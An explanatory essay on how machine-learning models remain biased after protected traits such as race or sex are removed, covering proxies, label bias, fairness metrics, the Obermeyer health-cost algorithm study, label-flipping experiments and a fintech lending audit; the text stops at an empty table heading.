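# How machine-learning systems become biased after sensitive traits are removed from their data

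## What deleting a protected trait does and does not do

Machine-learning systems help to decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a place in a medical programme. They learn from records of past cases, which often include a protected trait, meaning a characteristic such as race, sex or age that law or ethics restricts as a basis for decisions. Many developers delete the trait before training. Researchers call this practice fairness through unawareness and the resulting system a blind model. An aware model takes the protected trait, or an estimate of it, as an input. A course on MIT OpenCourseWare describes unawareness as the default fairness method in machine learning and then covers its failures.

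Deleting a protected trait guarantees that two people who differ only in that trait get the same prediction. But groups usually differ in other ways too, such as where they live, what they studied and which websites they visit. Whether a model trained without the trait treats one group worse depends on how well the remaining data predict the trait and how accurate the recorded outcomes are.

### How a model learns

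Suppose a developer uses past loans to build a model that predicts repayment for a lender. Each loan has inputs, which are facts known when the borrower applied (income, district, credit history), and a label, which is the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. A learning algorithm searches for a scoring rule whose predictions are close to the labels. The least-squares method, for instance, picks the rule r that minimizes the sum of (r(x) − y)² over all past loans, where x is the borrower's inputs and y is the label, 1 for "repaid" and 0 for "did not repay".

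With unlimited data, the best such rule scores each set of inputs by the share of borrowers with those inputs whose label is 1. The textbook chapter *Classification* compares this rule to a statistical lookup table. Real algorithms only approximate the table because there are far more combinations of inputs than borrowers, but blind models would have the same problem even with a perfect table. The lender turns the score into a decision by applying a cut-off. If a bad loan and a lost good customer cost the lender the same amount, a cut-off of 50% minimizes the total cost.

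The algorithm learns from the labels and has no access to the facts or decisions behind them. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, describes a British medical school that built a program in the 1980s to sort applications, using its own earlier admission files as examples. The program disadvantaged women and people with an immigrant background, apparently because the earlier selectors had done so. Label bias occurs when a label misstates the outcome of interest more often, or in a different direction, for one group than for another. This happened in a US health-care program that used the cost of patients' care as a measure of their need.

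### Why developers delete the trait

Developers delete protected traits partly out of legal caution. US credit law requires lenders to keep these traits out of the inputs of their scoring models, according to *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a course text for Stanford's MSE 125. Another reason is privacy. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022) describe risks that collecting and using demographic data can create for individuals and communities, and a developer who never holds the data avoids some of them.

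Stanford MSE 125 says that unawareness, or leaving a trait such as race out of a model's inputs, may be a reasonable rule and is sometimes a compulsory one, but is not enough to define fairness. That seems right, because the list of inputs doesn't show whether a model discriminates. The rule also has intuitive appeal, since a model that isn't given race seems unable to discriminate by race, and anyone can check compliance by reading the list.

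### Proxies and redundant encoding

A proxy is an input, or a combination of inputs, that partly or wholly reveals the protected trait. Some proxies are single inputs. A surname may strongly suggest ethnic origin, and an applicant with a degree from a women's college is almost certainly female. A developer who thinks of these proxies can delete them too.

Combinations of inputs are harder to deal with. *Classification* gives the example of visits to Pinterest, which had a small correlation with being female in the United States when it was written. One such correlation is nearly useless for guessing a person's sex, but a browsing history contains hundreds, and together they allow a much better guess. Suppose two groups are the same size and the inputs are independent and bell-shaped, each with an average that differs between the groups by a fifth of a standard deviation. The best guess of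 a person's group is right 54% of the time with one input, 84% with 100, and about 98% with 400.

Sometimes a combination of features reveals a protected trait through logic more than statistics. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) gives an example from a German credit dataset that contains no single women borrowing to buy a car. Neither marital status nor loan purpose alone reveals an applicant's sex, but a single applicant in that dataset who is borrowing to buy a car must be a man.

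When the remaining inputs reveal the trait this well, computer scientists say that the data contain a redundant encoding of it. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) lists redundant encoding among discriminatory practices in which a decision-maker replaces an explicit test for group membership with another test that is equivalent in practice. The paper says this defeats "fairness through blindness". It gives the example of Facebook, where an informal study had found that the stated preferences of a man's male friends could predict whether he was interested in men, so deleting his own entry would almost surely not hide it. Redlining, the refusal of financial services to whole neighbourhoods because of who lives there, is an older form of the same practice. A redundant encoding can do harm even if nobody has noticed it. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*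 (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) dismisses "unawareness", or deleting the trait, as ineffective solely because redundant encodings exist.

Deleting the proxies as well is usually unworkable, according to the online course text *Fairness-Aware Machine Learning*, partly because nobody can foresee every pattern that approximates the trait. The law professors Prince and Schwarcz add, in the 2020 law-review article *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, that a system denied the obvious proxies will use less intuitive ones instead. *Classification* gives the extreme example of an imaginary start-up that predicts income from DNA. Its model would rely largely on ancestry, and removing a handful of genetic markers would not prevent that.

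### The averaging formula

How much of the group difference returns? Write X for the inputs that remain after the deletion, Y for the label and a for a group. The best blind prediction for a person with inputs X is

E(Y | X) = Σₐ P(a | X) × E(Y | X, a)

The left-hand side is the average label among people with inputs X. On the right, P(a | X) is the share of those people who belong to group a, and E(Y | X, a) is the average label among those members of group a, which is what an ideal aware model would predict for them. The sum runs over all groups, so the blind model averages the group-specific predictions, weighted by the probability of each group given X. The formula is an identity of probability theory, so any algorithm that comes close to the best blind prediction comes close to this average without being programmed to, whether or not it estimates the person's group.

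Proxies therefore bring group differences back into the predictions. The more X reveals about the trait, the closer one of the weights gets to 1 and the closer the blind prediction gets to the aware one. When X encodes the trait completely, deleting the trait doesn't change the predictions.

Deleting the trait also pools the groups, so everyone with the same remaining features gets the same prediction, even where the groups differ. Suppose an exam understates one group's ability by ten points. A model that sees the trait can learn the correction from past results. Without the trait, the model underrates that group and overrates the other, which widens the gap between their predictions. *Classification* gives a medical example in which the right medication sometimes depends on race, where race correlates with underlying causes, and forcing prescriptions to ignore race can harm the patient.

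### A worked example with two districts

In a hypothetical city, groups A and B are the same size, and 60% of the people in each would repay a loan. But past records mislabel a quarter of B's good payers as bad, so the recorded repayment rates are 60% for A and 45% for B. The city has a northern district, where 80% of A lives, and a southern district, where 80% of B lives. Within each group, district is unrelated to repayment.

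A developer deletes group membership and trains a model on the district alone. In the north, 80% of residents belong to A, so the formula gives 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 45% = 57%. In the south, the weights are reversed, so it gives 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 45% = 48%. With a cut-off of 50%, everyone in the north gets a loan and nobody in the south does. As a result, 80% of A and 20% of B get loans, even though the two groups repay equally often.

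A model that uses group membership would predict 60% for every member of A and 45% for every member of B, so it would approve all of A and none of B. If the developer deletes both group membership and district, the model predicts the overall recorded rate, 52.5%, for everyone and approves them all.

| Model | Prediction | A approved | B approved | Gap in approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aware | 60% for A, 45% for B | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
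| Blind, with district | 57% north, 48% south | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| Blind, without district | 52.5% for all | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

Deleting the trait helped here because the district is an imperfect guide to the group, which reduced the effect of the error in the records. The average prediction is now 55.2% for A and 49.8% for B, a difference of 5.4 points, compared with 15 in the aware model. How much deletion helps depends on segregation and, rather arbitrarily, on the cut-off. If only 60% of each group lived in its main district, the predictions would be 54% and 51%, and everyone would get a loan.

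The proxy did damage only because the recorded outcomes also differed between the groups. If the records had been accurate, both groups would have shown 60%, the district would not have helped predict the outcome, and the blind model would have approved everyone. A proxy can do this damage whether the recorded difference is real or an error.

Classroom demonstrations sometimes overstate the case against removing a protected trait. In a simulation from Stanford's MSE 125, the difference between two groups' average predictions grows from 10.5 to 14.7 points when the trait is removed. But the model without the trait also lacks a second input, the borrower's underlying ability to repay. That ability is unrelated to group in the simulation, so an ideal model without only the trait would have shown a smaller difference, as in the two districts.

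Removing the district did no harm because it carried no information about repayment beyond what it revealed about the group. Real proxies usually do carry other information about the outcome. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015), given to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, describes Evolv, a company that built software to predict which employees would quit. One of its best predictors was the distance between home and work. Evolv dropped it after recognizing that distance could be a proxy for race because American cities are racially segregated, but other companies kept using it. Barocas and Selbst find no obvious point at which an input's correlation with a protected group becomes worrisome, or at which the input is relevant enough to keep despite that correlation.

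### Measuring the difference

The last column of the table gives the selection-rate gap, which is the difference between two groups in the share who receive the favourable decision. Researchers call a gap of zero demographic parity. Hardt and colleagues object to parity as a goal on two grounds. A lender can meet it by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the approval rates match. Even a perfect predictor of repayment also violates parity if the groups repay at different rates.

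Hardt and colleagues propose using the true-positive gap instead, which is the difference between two groups in the share of deserving cases that the model approves. Here, the deserving cases are people who would repay a loan. They call a gap of zero equal opportunity. For the blind model that uses district, the approval rates among people who would repay are again 80% and 20%, a gap of 60 points. The two gaps are equal only because, within each group, people who would repay are spread across the districts in the same way as people who would not.

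Calibration measures whether the predicted probability of an outcome matches the rate at which it occurs within each group. The aware model is perfectly calibrated against the records, since it predicts repayment rates of 60% for group A and 45% for group B, and the records show the same rates. The blind model is not, because it predicts 57% for all northerners, while their recorded rate is 60% in group A and 45% in group B. But the aware model rejects everyone in group B, and its 45% prediction for them is 15 points below their true repayment rate. Calibration therefore doesn't protect against a biased label, and an auditor who had only the records would rate the aware model best even though it is the worst lender in the table. The true-positive gap can fail in the same way if the auditor counts only people recorded as good as deserving.

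Good calibration within groups can be a sign that a blind model has reconstructed the trait. Ordinary training tends to produce this calibration, as *Classification* explains, but only if the model can detect group membership from its inputs. If recorded outcome rates differ between groups at the same X, a model that could not tell the groups apart would predict their combined rate and so be miscalibrated within groups.

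These measures also conflict with one another. The best-known dispute concerns COMPAS, a score used in Broward County, Florida, to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In the data that Stanford MSE 125 reanalyses, 42% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend within two years had a medium or high score, against 22% of the white ones. Yet the score was roughly calibrated, because Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates. An imperfect predictor cannot in general have equal error rates and be calibrated in both groups unless the outcome is equally common in each, so somebody has to choose which measure to satisfy.

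US law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment is a decision based on a protected trait, or on a proxy chosen to stand for it. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral rule harms one group more than another without adequate justification, though how far that doctrine still reaches is a separate legal question. In the example, the aware lender risks a claim of disparate treatment, and the blind lender risks a claim of disparate impact. Cofone, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem*, calls this a paradox because a developer must ignore the protected trait to avoid disparate treatment but consider it to avoid disparate impact.

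### What counts as proxy discrimination

Nearly everyone condemns proxy discrimination, but people define it differently. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) sorts the competing definitions.

The loosest definition of a proxy is any input that correlates with the protected trait. This covers too much, because almost everything correlates with race at least weakly. Tschantz gives the counterexample of a genetic test for the sickle-cell allele. The result correlates with race, but a doctor who uses it to predict sickle-cell anaemia is using direct evidence, and it would be odd to call that discrimination by proxy, however strong the correlation.

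Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, therefore also require causal use, meaning that some computation inside the model must both be strongly associated with the trait and influence the output. In their examples, a bank that refuses applicants from mostly Black postcodes uses a proxy for race, while one that refuses a mixture of postcodes unrelated to race does not, even though it could have inferred race from the same data. A third bank lends in white areas only to applicants who are keen on a loan, and in Black areas only to those who are not. If half of each group is keen, approval rates are equal and the selection-rate gap is zero, but the bank has still sorted people by race. Detecting this reliably requires inspecting the model's workings. Datta and colleagues leave it to human judgement whether a given use of a proxy is acceptable,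 for instance because a business needs it.

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, define the matter by an imagined intervention. Set the proxy P to one value for everybody, then to another. If the distribution of predictions R does not change, there is no discrimination based on that proxy:

P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′)) for all p and p′

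Here "do" means setting a value rather than observing it. Under this definition, deleting a proxy is enough only when the proxy affects none of the remaining inputs. Suppose the language spoken at home, P, shifts a test score, X, by β for each unit of P. If a model uses X but not P, P still influences its output through X. To cancel that influence, the model has to compute its output as R = λ(X − βP), which requires P as an input. Kilbertus and colleagues also assume that the trait is a cause of the proxy, but Tschantz doubts that this fits every case. An employer might use willingness to gather shopping carts as a proxy for low medical costs, although neither causes the other and good health causes both.

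Prince and Schwarcz say proxy discrimination requires that an input's usefulness to the decision-maker come at least partly from its link to the protected group. Tschantz makes this test stricter by requiring that the proxy add no information about the outcome once the protected trait is known. The district in the worked example fully meets this test, since it predicts nothing within each group. Commuting distance probably does not, because a long journey is a reason to quit a job whatever one's race. It might still count under Prince and Schwarcz's definition, since part of its predictive power could come from its link to race.

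This last definition seems closest to what people object to in a blind model, but it is hard to apply. The natural check is to train the model with and without the protected trait and see whether it relies less on the suspected proxy when the trait is included. A developer who never collected the trait cannot do this. Even with the data, as Tschantz notes, some algorithms split the weight between two equally informative inputs, so each looks like a proxy for the other. Tschantz treats proxy discrimination as a cluster of related concerns with no single clear definition, and Sonna and Grastien still described the question as unsettled in 2025. They do prove that wherever a proxy exists in their logical sense, one can build two decision rules that agree on every real person, only one of which uses the protected trait.

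## A health-care program that used cost to stand for need

US hospitals picked patients for extra care using a score with a real error in its records, like the invented one in the two-district example. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, although race was not an input. Companies usually keep such models secret, so outsiders can document a disparity but have to guess at its cause. These researchers had the inputs, the predictions and the label, as well as the patients' later health records.

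### How the score picked patients

High-risk care management programs give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses, extra primary-care appointments and help with coordinating their treatment. The programs are expensive, so a health system has to choose whom to enrol. Ideally it would choose the patients who would benefit most, but nobody can observe how the same patient would do both with and without the program. Health systems therefore assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and use predictive tools to identify them. According to industry estimates cited by Obermeyer and colleagues, these tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

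The score in the study used one year of insurance claims to predict a patient's total medical spending in the following year, which was its label. Its inputs were age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for enrolment in the program. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary-care doctors, who considered whether they would benefit from it.

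Cost was a defensible label because the program was partly meant to save money and insurance claims record spending well. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind, including this one, it measured their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

### Why equal cost did not mean equal illness

Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary-care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. They first checked the score against cost, the label it was trained to predict, and found it roughly calibrated within each group. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

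The researchers then compared the patients' health and found that, at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, a difference of 26%. Black patients were also less healthy than white patients with the same score on measures that don't depend on counting diagnoses. They had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function, higher cholesterol and more severe anaemia. Using earlier medical studies, the researchers calculated that the blood pressure difference implied a 7.6% difference in mortality and the diabetes difference implied a 30% difference.

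A score that predicts cost accurately can still misjudge illness, because illness produces a bill only when the patient gets care. Of two patients with the same conditions, one may see specialists and have surgery while the other has trouble getting to appointments and goes without. The second patient's claims are smaller. The model learns from past cases, correctly, that people with such claims also cost less the following year, so it gives the second patient a lower score. That patient has to become sicker than the first to reach the same cut-off.

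In the hospital's data, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The difference was still $1,144 when the researchers held the specific illnesses constant. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

A simple comparison of average costs would not have revealed this. Black patients in the sample cost 12% more on average than white patients ($8,442 against $7,540), so the label did not look skewed against them. But they also had 58% more active conditions (an average of 1.9 against 1.2).

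All these patients had insurance, so a lack of cover does not explain the lower costs. Obermeyer and colleagues point to obstacles that come with poverty, such as poor transport and competing demands from work or child care, and to patients' dealings with doctors. In a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor, those who saw a Black doctor accepted significantly more of the recommended preventive care. In *The long road to fairer algorithms*, Kusner and Loftus (2020) attribute the lower costs to systemic racism that has hindered access to treatment. The hospital data cannot show which of these causes mattered most, but the score would have the same fault whichever it was.

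Giving the model race as an input would hardly have helped. At a given score, care for Black patients cost only 3% to 4% more than care for white patients, so including race would have raised Black patients' scores slightly and left most of the difference in illness between the two groups. Adding race can help more when the error is in an input. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* describes a health-risk model for a population whose records understated family history more for Black participants. Without race, the model underpredicted their risk. When the researchers added race, Black participants' share of the higher-risk half rose from 66.1% to 74.4%. A model trained to predict cost cannot learn such a correction, because the error is in its label.

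### What changing the label did

To measure how large the problem was, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. Among patients above the 97th percentile, whom the hospital identified automatically, the Black share rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation is a benchmark rather than a usable rule, because it relies on race and on health records from the year that the score is supposed to predict.

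In a more practical test, the researchers trained three new models that differed only in the label they predicted. None used race, and all were tested on patients left out of the training data. One model predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would be active that year. The table shows who and what fell within the top 3% of each model's scores.

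| Label | Black share of patients | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group. The model trained on conditions was worse at finding expensive patients, as expected, but the patients it identified accounted for almost as much of the avoidable cost. That matters because these programs work mainly by preventing crises that end in hospital, while increasing spending on primary care and help at home. A hospital that wanted to prevent emergencies would have lost very little by training on conditions instead of total cost, and would have done better still by training on avoidable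 cost.

The new label may still understate Black patients' illness, though probably by less than cost does. It counts only diagnosed conditions, and Black patients in the sample made fewer outpatient visits, 4.3 a year against 4.9.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering about 3.7 million commercially insured patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers to replace the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, keeping the rest of the method the same, including the exclusion of race. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

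### What happened to the score

The study did not name the company that made the algorithm, but press reports identified it as Optum, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group. Soon after publication, New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth and called on Optum to stop using the algorithm or provide evidence against the study, according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. They also called the results unlawful in New York, "whether intentional or not". In the letter, quoted in Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*, the regulators argued that relying on past spending compounded the racial biases that Black patients already faced.

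Optum thanked the researchers for confirming that the model predicted cost well. But in a statement to Healthcare Finance News, it called both the hospital's use of the model and the researchers' conclusions misleading, saying the cost model was only one of many pieces of information for selecting patients. It said the most important of the others was the doctor's expertise. An industry analyst speaking to Fierce Healthcare similarly asked whether the fault lay in the tool or in how the hospital used it.

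The hospital's records can be used to test this defence, because doctors there had discretion. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random within each band of the score would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health would have given 29.2%, so the doctors corrected only a small part of the score's error. Doctors at other hospitals may have used the score more carefully, but it is hard to see why they would have done much better with the same information.

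According to a 2019 news report in the AI Incident Database, Obermeyer was working with Optum, without pay, to improve the algorithm. It is unclear whether Optum later changed the label in the product it sells. The 84% reduction comes from a joint experiment and does not show that hospitals ever received a corrected score. Wyden (2024) still used the case as a warning in a February statement to the US Senate Finance Committee, which had invited Obermeyer to appear.

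The study has had a clearer effect on how people check other algorithms. Chicago Booth's *Holding algorithmic bias at bay* describes an initiative that has helped health-care organizations review their algorithms since November 2019. The initiative often finds the same fault, which it calls label-choice bias, in which an algorithm accurately predicts its target but the target is wrong for the decision. The initiative's handbook, the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021) from Chicago Booth's Center for Applied AI, tells auditors to begin by defining the problem the algorithm is meant to solve.

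Some tools never used cost as the label. A score at the US Department of Veterans Affairs predicts whether a patient will die or enter hospital within 90 days, according to OncoDaily's *Performance Drift in a National Population Health Risk Algorithm* (2025). These outcomes are closer to need than cost is, although a hospital stay also depends partly on access to a hospital. Researchers have also tried to automate the choice of label. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that a measure called AEquity could be used to pick the least biased of the three labels in the table above, using a sample of 1,024 patients. People still have to think of the alternative labels and collect the data for them.

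### Planting errors in the labels

Nobody knows the true need of each patient in the hospital's records, so the case cannot show how a given amount of label bias affects a model. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, avoided this problem by adding their own label errors to seven datasets that are popular in fairness research. Five are tables of records, such as Adult, which uses 1994 US census data and records whether a person earns more than $50,000, and Folktables, which uses more recent census surveys and records whether a person has a job. The other two contain chest X-rays and skin images. Adult appears twice in the results, once with gender as the protected trait and once with marital status.

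The researchers set aside part of each dataset, unaltered, for testing. In the rest, they flipped some of the disadvantaged group's favourable labels to unfavourable. For example, flipping 20% of the labels in Adult means recording a fifth of the high-earning women as low earners. In the X-rays, the favourable label is a recorded disease, because it brings treatment, so a flip imitates a missed diagnosis in a woman. The researchers then trained blind models on the altered data and measured the true-positive gap on the unaltered part. They repeated each experiment ten times.

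They also measured how strong the proxies were by training a second model on each dataset to guess the protected trait from the main model's inputs. They scored this second model by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means that the inputs separate the groups perfectly. Because the second model uses all the inputs together, the AUC also captures proxies formed by combinations of inputs.

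The table gives average results for logistic regression (a simple statistical model) on the tabular records and for neural networks on the images.

| Dataset and trait | Proxy AUC | Gap, no flips | Gap, 20% flipped | Gap, all flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, gender | 0.998 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Adult, marital status | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Crime, race | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
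| Adult, gender | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Skin images, skin type | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| German credit, age | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Compas, race | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Folktables, race | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

When the researchers flipped every favourable label of the disadvantaged group, the gap grew by 0.47 on both Adult (gender) and the X-rays, but by 0.04 on Folktables. The group sizes and outcome rates that Ceccon and colleagues report imply that the flips changed about 4% of all labels in Adult and about 6% in Folktables, so the number of wrong labels does not explain why the gap grew more on Adult.

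### How proxies direct the error

The averaging formula for blind models explains most of this pattern. Write a for the advantaged group, d for the disadvantaged group, f for the share of favourable labels flipped, and Y′ for the label after flipping. If the flips are random, the best blind prediction from the altered data is

E(Y′ | X) = P(a | X) × E(Y | X, a) + P(d | X) × (1 − f) × E(Y | X, d)

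When f is 1, the second term disappears. The model then predicts the advantaged group's rate multiplied by the probability that the person belongs to that group.

Suppose 80% of people with certain qualifications deserve the favourable decision, whichever group they belong to. With strong proxies, the inputs might show that one of these people has a 95% chance of belonging to the disadvantaged group, and so a 5% chance of belonging to the advantaged group. The model predicts 5% × 80% = 4% for this person, and 95% × 80% = 76% for someone with the opposite chances. With a cut-off of 50%, it rejects the first person and accepts the second, though both are equally likely to deserve the favourable decision. Now suppose the inputs reveal nothing about group, and the disadvantaged group makes up 11% of the population, as it does in Folktables. The model then predicts 89% × 80% = 71% for everyone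 with those qualifications and accepts them all.

The results for each group fit this account. On Adult, flipping all the labels cut the share of high-earning women the model identified as high earners from 53% to 5%, while the share for men fell only from 61% to 60%. On Folktables, the share fell from 83% to 75% for white people and from 79% to 66% for people of other races. The model could not distinguish the two groups well, so the error affected both.

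The formula also shows why a small gap can be a bad sign. If the two groups are the same size and the inputs reveal nothing about group, everyone with those qualifications gets a prediction of 40% and is refused. Something close to this happened on Compas, the dataset behind the dispute over the reoffending score, where the favourable label means that a defendant did not reoffend. With all the labels flipped, the model correctly identified only 22% of the white defendants who did not reoffend, down from 85%, and 7% of the Black ones, down from 68%. The gap hardly changed because the model had become nearly useless for both groups. Another model in the experiment, a support vector classifier, identified none of these defendants in either group, so its true-positive gap was zero.

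The errors that Ceccon and colleagues planted were simpler than real ones. They flipped labels in one direction only, and the flips depended on group membership but not on a person's other circumstances, which usually affect real errors too. In the hospital's data, the shortfall in spending was probably larger for patients who lived far from a clinic or could not take time off work, and a model could learn that pattern directly from past bills without identifying the racial group. Flipping every label is also an extreme case, so the column for 20% is a better guide to what a developer might encounter. At that level, the gap grew by 0.13 on Adult (gender) and by 0.08 on the X-rays, but did not change on Folktables.

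The untouched test data were random samples of the original datasets, so they kept any errors those datasets contained. Compas, for instance, relies on records of reoffending that may reflect where the police look for crime. The experiments therefore measure the effect of adding label bias to data that may already have some. The datasets also differ in ways other than proxy strength, such as the size of the disadvantaged group and how common the favourable outcome is, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of proxy strength.

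### Too few examples or wrong labels

People often blame a model's bias on training data with too few examples from one group. Kusner and Loftus give this as the likely reason when face-detection software struggles with Black faces. Ceccon and colleagues tested the idea by removing 20%, 80% and all of the disadvantaged group from the training data, but not from the test data.

This had surprisingly little effect. On Folktables, the true-positive gap stayed at 0.05 even when the training data included only white people. On Compas, it went from 0.17 to 0.16. The gap grew significantly in only two cases, from 0.08 to 0.21 on Adult (gender) and from 0.01 to 0.06 on the X-rays. Mislabelling a fifth of the group's favourable cases did more harm than deleting four-fifths of the group. On Adult (gender), the gap was 0.21 with the wrong labels and 0.09 with four-fifths of the women deleted. On the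 X-rays, the corresponding gaps were 0.09 and 0.03.

The likely reason is that a rule learned from one group often works tolerably well for another. If education and working hours predict income in a similar way for men and women, a model can learn much of how to predict women's incomes from data on men. Wrong labels teach it a different rule for anyone whose data resembles a woman's. A rule may carry over badly when the inputs differ between groups, as faces do, so these results don't refute the usual explanation of failures in face detection.

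The researchers also combined the two problems. In six of the eight comparisons with a fifth of the favourable labels flipped, the gap was smaller when the disadvantaged group was left out of the training data altogether than when it was included. This suggests that adding more people from a group can hurt that group if their labels are wrong. The evidence is thin, because in five of those six comparisons the difference was smaller than its standard deviation. Ceccon and colleagues warn against using their results to justify neglecting inclusion. They recommend saving scarce, carefully labelled data from disadvantaged groups for testing models, where it can reveal errors that training data would hide.

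For developers who lack such data, Ceccon and colleagues propose measuring, as a warning sign, how much better a model separates favourable from unfavourable cases in one group than in the other. This gap grew with the planted errors in nearly every dataset, though barely on Compas. But a large gap can also reflect a real difference between the groups, and the authors concede that it may not be possible to tell which is the cause from the data alone.

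### What removing the proxies can and cannot do

If strong proxies concentrate the error in one group, removing them should spread it more evenly. Ceccon and colleagues tested this by deleting the input most correlated with the protected trait, retraining the model, and repeating both steps until the remaining inputs predicted the trait no better than chance. They report results for Adult (gender) and Folktables. Flipped labels widened the gap less as the proxies became weaker on both datasets, and the change was greater on Adult, which initially had stronger proxies. This is better evidence for the role of proxies than the comparison between datasets, because the people and the labels stay the same.

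When the researchers planted no errors but deleted the input most correlated with marital status from Adult, the gaps in selection rate and true-positive rate both fell sharply. The same step had almost no effect on Folktables, where the proxies were weak.

Even so, deletion leaves the wrong labels in the data. The model still learns that some deserving people are undeserving, and without proxies it applies that error to everyone with similar inputs. A developer who measured only the gap could mistake this for a fix, since the gap on Compas was small when the model performed worst. Kusner and Loftus say unawareness leaves researchers a hard choice between removing all bias from their data and keeping biased data, because most data carry some bias.

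In the hospital's case, the obvious input to delete would be past spending. A model given only diagnoses would have no record that Black patients had smaller bills than white patients with the same illnesses. It would predict the average cost for both groups and so ignore the $1,144 difference. Milliman (2020), which sells a similar family of risk scores, offers some indirect support for this. It tested two of its own diagnosis-based models on Medicare patients and found no sign of racial bias by the definition in Obermeyer's study. A company's test of its own product is weak evidence, and the Medicare population is different, but the result is what one would expect if past bills caused much of the bias.

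A model that predicted cost from diagnoses would still rank patients by how much their illnesses usually cost to treat. Someone with dangerously high blood pressure and few other problems might cost little to treat for years before having a stroke, and would get a low score until then.

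## A lender whose model never saw race or sex

The hospital score failed because cost was a poor measure of need. Lenders have a better label, since whether a borrower repaid is close to what they want to predict. But their models can still misjudge groups. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited a US fintech platform that lends online using automated decisions. They found signs that its model, which saw neither sex nor race, overestimated the risk of lending to women and underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers.

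### The loans and the borrowers

The platform approves and prices unsecured personal loans without human involvement. It gave the researchers records of 79,251 three-year loans made in 2019, including the monthly repayments and all the inputs to its risk model.

Most earlier audits of online lenders lacked those inputs. Some compared approval rates or interest rates between groups, but these can differ simply because creditworthiness does. Others adjusted for the available risk factors, which may be a small fraction of the thousands a lender uses. Even adjusting for every input would have missed the problem here, because a blind model gives identical terms to people with identical inputs, and the regression would correctly show no separate effect of race.

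US law bars lenders from collecting race or sex for loans other than mortgages, so the platform estimated both. It estimated sex from first names, and race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), a method US regulators also use. BISG starts with the racial make-up of everyone who has the borrower's surname, then adjusts it for where the borrower lives. If half the people with a surname are Black and half are white, and a Black American is four times as likely as a white American to live in the borrower's neighbourhood, the odds that the borrower is Black are 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. The calculation assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated among people of the same race.

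Coots and colleagues used the probabilities as weights, so this borrower's loan would count as 0.8 of a loan to a Black borrower and 0.2 of a loan to a white one. On that basis, 10.4% of the loans went to Black borrowers. The results were similar when they instead assigned each borrower the most likely race and sex.

### The profit test

The audit used a test that the economist Gary Becker first proposed. If a lender judges risk correctly and sets interest rates to match, loans to different groups should be about equally profitable.

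A lender that wants to earn 8% on one-year loans and expects 5% of borrowers to repay nothing has to charge 13.7% interest, because 95% of 1.137 is 1.08. If 7% of a group default, the lender earns only 5.7% on that group, and if 3% default, it earns 10.3%. An unusually low return on a group therefore suggests that the lender underestimated the group's risk and charged too little, and an unusually high return suggests that it charged too much.

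The researchers measured profit by the annualized internal rate of return. This is the yearly interest rate at which the repayments, discounted for the time they took to arrive, add up to the amount lent. This measure doesn't depend on the size of the loans.

| Borrowers | Defaulted | Average interest rate | Lender's return |
|---|---|---|---|
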